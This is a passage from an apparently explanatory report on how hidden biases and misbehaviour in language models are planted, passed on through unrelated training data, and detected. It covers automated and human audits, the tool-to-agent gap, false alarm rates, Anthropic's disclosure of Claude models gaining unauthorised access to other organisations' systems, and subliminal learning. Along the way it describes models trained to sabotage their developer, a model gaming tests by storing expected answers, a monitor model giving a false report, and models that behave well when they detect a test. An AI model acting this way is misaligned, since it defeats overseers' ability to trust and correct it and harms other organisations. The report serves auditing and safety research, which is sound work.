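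Sheshadri and colleagues also report results for the model that is sceptical of AI regulation. On the version trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits through plain conversation, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with each of two tools that send many prompts. These results are weaker evidence than those for the model that favours Anthropic researchers, because this was one of 12 models on which the researchers had adjusted their tools, while the agent had never faced the other model during the tools' development.

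### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave a language model each tool's output along with the true habit, and asked it whether the output would help an auditor discover that habit. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

One reason is that the agent underused good tools. It never had the model continue ordinary text in two thirds of the audits where that tool was available. The automated version of the tool reliably exposed the habits of some document-trained models, but the agent succeeded on those models only about 15% of the time when it had to write the text itself. When it could supply the beginning of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

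Other tools misled the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent sent the model only about a third as many prompts as it otherwise would. In half of these audits, it used those prompts to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating them. On the easiest models, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

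The agent also failed to recognise evidence that its tools provided. One model writes code that passes tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. One of the model's sparse autoencoder features was about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more cheerful as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent reported it as sycophancy.

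Seeing that a clue fits a known habit is much easier than working out the habit from the clue. A tool can therefore look excellent to a researcher who planted the habit but be useless to an auditor who doesn't know what it is. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might close some of the gap, according to the paper. But the tools themselves would still limit what it could find, for example through which prompts they cover.

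### The missing false alarm rate

Sheshadri and colleagues do not report any audits of models without planted habits. The agent's instructions also state that the model has a planted habit and encourage the agent to finish with close to ten guesses. If the agent audited ordinary Llama with the same instructions, it would probably still list suspected habits.

The success rates therefore measure how often a list of up to ten guesses contains the planted habit, not how often an individual guess is right. If the agent always made ten guesses and at most one was correct, a success rate of 58% would mean that about 6% of its guesses identified the planted habit. Some of the other guesses might describe real habits of the original Llama, which the researchers did not try to remove. The researchers also don't report how often the agent would succeed by guessing without contacting the model. That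 rate could be considerable for flattery, an obvious guess about any chatbot, but is probably close to zero for praising only Anthropic researchers.

Suppose a company uses the agent to audit 100 models, 10 of which have a hidden habit, and the agent correctly flags 58% of those 10. If it also flags 20% of the 90 clean models, it will flag about 6 models correctly and 18 wrongly, so about a quarter of its flags will be right. If it flags only 2% of the clean models, about three quarters of its flags will be right, even though its success rate is still 58%.

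An auditor can still use a list with many wrong guesses by testing each guess on fresh replies. This only works if the true habit is on the list, so the success rate is the right measure for this purpose.

The researchers also checked their models for habits that nobody had planted. An automated scan of 11,060 audit transcripts found that 20.3% contained an error in which the model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all these transcripts came from models with the stronger secrecy training. The researchers traced the error to a mistake in the data for that training, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. Correcting the data reduced the error in the worst affected model from 66.3% of replies on a special test to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

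This was a real trained habit that nobody intended, and it was frequent enough to find by reading ordinary transcripts. The scan also flagged other odd behaviours, but when the researchers sampled about 17,000 new replies to see whether these would recur, none appeared in even 1% of them. Most may have been chance events, and an auditor who reads thousands of transcripts can easily collect such false alarms.

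### A blind audit with two clean models

Anthropic audits its models before releasing them, using an internal version of Petri and a human reviewer. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested a lighter version of this process on five models. Three had been trained to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it, and two were benign. The automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. The reviewer, Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

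Bowman classified all five correctly. He estimated a probability above 97% that each saboteur was trying to harm the company, and below 50% for each benign model. The benign models still raised some suspicion. One of them, acting as a monitor of other AI systems, gave a clearly false report, but Bowman found no other clear examples.

The automated agent did much worse alone, since its summary report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged almost every incriminating conversation with the other two, but these were too few to stand out in the report or the averages. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 9 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average rises only from 2.00 to 2.07. Bowman caught these two models by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

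The choice of reference model mattered here too. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the benign models also scored significantly worse than the released model, so an auditor who compared models against it could have raised two false alarms.

Five models are too few to estimate how reliable the process is. It caught all three saboteurs and cleared both benign models, but at the usual 95% level, those results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% and a false alarm rate as high as 78%. The conversations are stronger evidence than these counts because they contained open sabotage and sometimes a stated intention to commit it.

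The audit results are less informative about slight biases, which might never produce an incriminating conversation. Treutlein and colleagues make a similar point about models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes. To catch those models, an auditor might have to compare average performance over many tasks instead of reading individual conversations, and the researchers had not seen their automated agents do this effectively. A bias that raises a brand's share of answers from 1% to 1.5% would be hard to detect for the same reason. Models may also behave well when they detect a test, but this experiment did not examine that possibility.

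### What a developer's own audit can establish

Company audits can also fail by leaving out some of the evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. It had used an automated search to find about 141,000 relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. It found no other incidents as serious.

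The first search missed those transcripts because nobody had given them to Claude, not because Claude had misjudged them. Testing the reviewing model alone would not have revealed this problem, which was discovered only because of a request from outside the company.

Anthropic relies partly on its own audits to argue that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive (affecting their behaviour in general). The company's alignment assessment is one of four supports for this claim. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report claims only that the expected harm is low. It also acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

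METR staff reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

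This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. The review concerns catastrophic harm, which is very different from a preference for one brand. Still, if the company's methods cannot confidently rule out severe misalignment, there is little reason to expect them to rule out a slight bias that nobody was looking for.

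A model may also score well on a company's own tests because it was trained on similar ones. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks companies report. OpenAI's sycophancy scores have the same weakness. Blind tests like the one by Treutlein and colleagues help because they measure whether an audit finds a fault that is known to be there.

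Reading models' answers and written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

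Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now bases some monitors of its deployed models on tools of this kind, which resemble AuditBench's activation oracles. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They could be particularly useful for auditing trained biases, because models often don't mention the influence of race or religion in their written reasoning. But a description of internal activity can be wrong or too general, so an auditor would still need to confirm it with a paired test.

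## Preferences passed on through unrelated data

OpenAI found examples of its models' goblin habit by searching the fine-tuning data for the word "goblin". A model can also acquire a preference from data that never mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model fine-tuned only on lists of numbers can come to favour owls if the model that wrote the lists favoured owls. Developers often train one model on another's output (distillation) after filtering out unwanted content. If a preference can survive the filtering, checking the training data won't rule it out.

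### Owls from lists of numbers

The main experiment used two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, had a system prompt telling it to love owls. The researchers asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and kept only answers in a strict format, such as "285, 574, 384". They fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on these answers without the system prompt, then asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

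Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026. Students based on a version of GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on neutral data can also shift a model's preferences, so comparing the student only with the original model, without this control, could mislead.

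The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or solved maths problems step by step. Some teachers gave hostile and harmful answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. Their students gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the students' training data.

Students based on a different model generally did not pick up the preference. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed the preference to another GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

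### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version of the argument starts with a teacher and a student that have the same weights. Training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δₜ, which makes it favour owls. The change also slightly alters the numbers it writes, because the same weights produce all its answers. If J records how strongly each weight affects the numbers, the output changes by about JΔₜ. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

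Δₛ = η JᵀJΔₜ

where η is the size of the step. To check whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add the results:

Δₛ · Δₜ = η |JΔₜ|²

Because a square cannot be negative, a small enough training step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's if the teacher's numbers changed at all, even though the training data contains only numbers.

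For example, suppose each model has two weights, and the teacher's weights change by 0.3 and 0.1. Increasing the first weight raises the logit of a certain number, and increasing the second lowers it by the same amount, so the teacher's logit rises by 0.2. With η at 0.5, the student's weights change by 0.1 and −0.1. The student's second weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the distance between the models has fallen from 0.32 to 0.28. If the logit of "owl" depends mostly on the first weight, the student has become more likely to write "owl".

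The argument fails if the student starts with different weights than the teacher did. The student's numbers then depend on its weights in a different way, so the result is no longer a square and can be negative.

The theorem covers only a single tiny step, while real fine-tuning takes many. It also doesn't strictly apply to the main experiment, because the teacher got its preference for owls from a system prompt, which left its weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed direction to the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar direction. When they removed the direction from the teacher but kept the prompt, fine-tuning on its numbers passed on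 almost no preference.

This may also explain why some animal preferences transfer better than others. Adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to the original model did not make it name the animal, and students did not learn to favour those animals either.

### Looking for the bias in the data

Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the preferences in the training data by asking language models to classify the data, showing models many examples at once, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably.

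A reader would find little evidence of the teacher's preference in the numbers, because 285 has nothing to do with owls. The preference slightly changes how often the teacher writes certain numbers, and only the weights of a related model connect those changes to owls. A slight change in one number's frequency could easily be due to chance. Testing all the numbers together might show that the teacher's sequences differ from a neutral model's, but it would not show that the difference involves owls.

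The statistics that carry the preference may differ between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made artificial sequences by drawing each number at random, in proportion to how often the teacher began a sequence with it. These sequences passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the real ones in three small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% as much in four OLMo models. Shuffling the numbers had also removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

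The effect extends beyond numbers and code to paraphrased text. For *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), teachers based on GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and the researchers removed any that contained words related to the animal. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and 3.6 points for owls, but the increase for owls was not statistically significant.

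The teachers passed on their preferences even when they paraphrased insults. Students that learned from sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies" still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often, and the corresponding increase for eagles was 12.8 points. The published margins of error account for variation across the 50 test questions but not across repeated training runs, so they may be too narrow.

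Some data that carries a preference passes current filters. But Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, could often recover the general topic by analysing a whole dataset instead of single examples. They studied answers from teacher models that favoured subjects such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, after a filter had removed explicit references. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the list for a clean model's answer to the same prompt. Then they averaged the differences over the dataset and found the 20 closest topics in a large vocabulary. In one version of the test, the closest words for GPT-4.1's pro-British answers included "telly" and "bloke".

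When the clean answers came from the same model as the biased ones, the method identified the true topic in 97% of cases and wrongly suggested any given other topic in 7%. With clean answers from other models, these rates were 57% and 11%. The corresponding correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. These are the best results among several versions of the method.

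The topics are often broad, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and the method doesn't show whether the teacher was for or against them. Every answer in each test dataset came from a biased teacher, whereas a real dataset might contain only a few such answers. The method relies on the meaning of the text, so it offers little help with lists of numbers.

### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

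In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The weights form large tables, or matrices. For each matrix W₀ it adapts, LoRA learns two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

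W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the strength of the change, and r is the rank, which determines the size of the adapter. Full fine-tuning of a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 2 × 8 × 4,000 = 64,000.

Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with adapters of different ranks. The table shows how often the student named its teacher's favourite animal:

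| Animal | Original model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

For each animal, the preference grew stronger as the rank increased, then weakened at higher ranks. It disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues independently found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models.

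The student's preference also depended on its system prompt. The rank-32 student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Another student, trained with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, named wolves in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in less than 1% under the Qwen prompt. For the cat and eagle students trained with the Qwen prompt, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" produced most of the effect.

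The system prompt can therefore trigger a trained bias. An auditor might remove the prompt to separate the effects of training from those of written instructions. In this case, the preference would mostly disappear, and the auditor might wrongly attribute it to the prompt, even though the prompt does not mention wolves.

### Evidence from other kinds of training

Later experiments suggest that subliminal learning does not require LoRA. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, a reply to Nief and colleagues, Feng (2026) reported the effect at every rank and under full fine-tuning after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. Nief and colleagues had used 10,000 examples per dataset and listed a single learning rate, so their weak results at high ranks may partly reflect those settings.

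*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used 100,000 sequences to train Qwen3-VL, a model that also accepts images. Training multiplied the probability of the expected answer by about 48 on average at rank 8 and by about 31 at rank 256. This decline is much smaller than the one Nief and colleagues found, though the two studies used different models and measures. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect under full fine-tuning, in a Pythia model with only 160 million weights.

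The original results with GPT-4.1 don't settle the question, because Cloud and colleagues, like Gisler and colleagues, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works. The results fit the account by Nief and colleagues if the service uses LoRA, but contradict it if the service adjusts all the weights.

Tang and colleagues also found that a teacher can pass a preference to a student with a different origin, but the effect is much weaker than when the two share an origin. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students became more likely to name the animal than any control student, and the typical gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% of students passed that test, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. The largest gains between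 different models tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

Researchers still disagree about why the effect occurs and how easily it occurs under ordinary full fine-tuning of large chatbots. It is also unclear how well more complex biases, such as a political slant, would pass through unrelated data. Even if the effect requires LoRA, it could still affect many users, because LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services.

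*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the *Nature* version of the original study, suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data came from. For example, a developer could audit the teacher before using its output, though this would help only if the audit found the teacher's bias.

### Amplifying a preference with a small add-on

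An auditor can also look for the preference in the finished model. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta et al., 2026) proposes a method that, like Diff Mining, compares the suspect model with its base model. The method produces a version of the base model in which the preference is easier to see, whereas Diff Mining lists tokens.

To create suspect models, the researchers planted a preference for owls in one copy of Llama-3.2-3B and a preference for the soft drink Fanta in another. As each copy continued number sequences, they trained it to bring its probabilities closer to those of a teacher model with a biased system prompt. They stopped training once the copy often named its favourite when asked about animals or soft drinks but didn't mention it elsewhere.

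This training adjusted all the weights, so it is further evidence that a preference can spread without LoRA. However, the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, including the probability of "owl", not just from its numbers. In a similar experiment by Tang and colleagues, ignoring the probabilities of animal names sharply reduced the effect.

To audit a suspect model, the researchers keep the base model's weights fixed and attach a *cartridge*. This is a short block of learned internal activity that the model treats like text it has already read. They train the cartridge on 5,000 everyday instructions, such as those a chatbot user might write, until the base model's probabilities resemble the suspect's. The mismatch between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

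D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵧ P(y) ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

P(y) is the suspect's probability for token y, Q(y) is the probability from the base model with its cartridge, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the suspect gives "Fanta" a probability of 2% and "water" 98%, while the base model with its cartridge gives them 1% and 99%. The divergence is

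0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

Training searches for the cartridge c that makes the average divergence over all the prompts x as small as possible:

minimise over c: average over x of D(P_suspect(· | x) ‖ P_base+c(· | x))

The cartridge is too small to copy every difference between the models, so it mainly captures differences that recur across many prompts. Suppose the suspect's logit for "Fanta" is higher than the base model's by 0.6, 0.1, 0.5 and 0 on four prompts. An add-on that could only raise the logit by the same amount everywhere would do best with roughly the average, 0.3. It would then raise the logit even on the last prompt, where the two models' logits were equal. A real cartridge is more flexible, but it works on a similar principle.

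One measurement supports this explanation. The researchers broke the difference between the owl model and its base into components. The eight strongest contained 86% of the shift towards owls but only 51% of the total difference.

### What the audits found

Petri, the auditing agent from Anthropic, then questioned each model in 30 separate sessions. The table shows how often it named the planted preference:

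| Model questioned | Owls | Fanta |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 33% |
| Base model with a 16-token cartridge | 70% | 100% |
| Base model with a LoRA adapter | 10% | 47% |
| Copy of the base model with all weights trained | 17% | 47% |

The rise for owls is about 2.7 standard errors, and the rise for Fanta is too large to be due to chance. The AuditBench investigator agent did worse overall but also improved, from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta.

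The larger add-ons probably did worse because they had enough capacity to also copy the suspect model's tendency not to mention its preference on unrelated prompts. Among cartridges of 4 to 64 tokens, the preference was also strongest at 16 tokens and weaker at larger sizes. But size isn't the whole explanation, because LoRA adapters didn't exceed 47% for Fanta at any rank from 1 to 256.

Talaei and colleagues think the cartridge works better because it resembles the source of the bias. A system prompt influences a model through the same kind of internal activity that a cartridge contains, so the cartridge can approximate the prompt that gave the teacher its preference. The method may therefore work less well on biases that come from a reward or from ordinary training data. The researchers expect difficulty with biases that involve many separate changes, and they have not tested political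 slant or demographic stereotypes.

The method still found the owl preference in 28 of 30 sessions after the suspect had received further training in mathematics. It also worked when the teacher's prompt described an owl or Fanta without naming it. On a second model, Qwen3-4B, detection rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta, but an auditor would still miss the preference in most sessions.

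### False alarms and access

Talaei and colleagues do not report testing the method on a model without a planted preference. Petri's instructions also said that the model had a hidden preference, which encouraged Petri to find one. In about a quarter of sessions, Petri reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted.

If each session has a 25% chance of producing this false report, the chance that at least one of ten sessions will do so is

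1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

Talaei and colleagues therefore advise against flagging a model because of a single session. An auditor could look for a recurring preference, but without the cartridge, Petri reported owls in only 37% of sessions, not much more often than nuclear energy. A rate of 70% would stand out more clearly if the cartridge didn't also amplify the false reports.

The researchers suggest trying several sizes of cartridge and using the strongest result, which makes a false alarm by chance more likely. A harmless change could also cause one. If fine-tuning had made a model slightly more likely to mention dogs, the cartridge might make it seem obsessed with them. To measure this risk, the researchers could fine-tune Llama on numbers from a neutral teacher, attach a cartridge in the same way, and count how often Petri repeatedly reports the same preference.

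Both models in these tests were small, with 3 to 4 billion weights. Like Diff Mining, the method needs access to the base model and the suspect model's output probabilities, so it is mainly useful to developers and auditors of open models.
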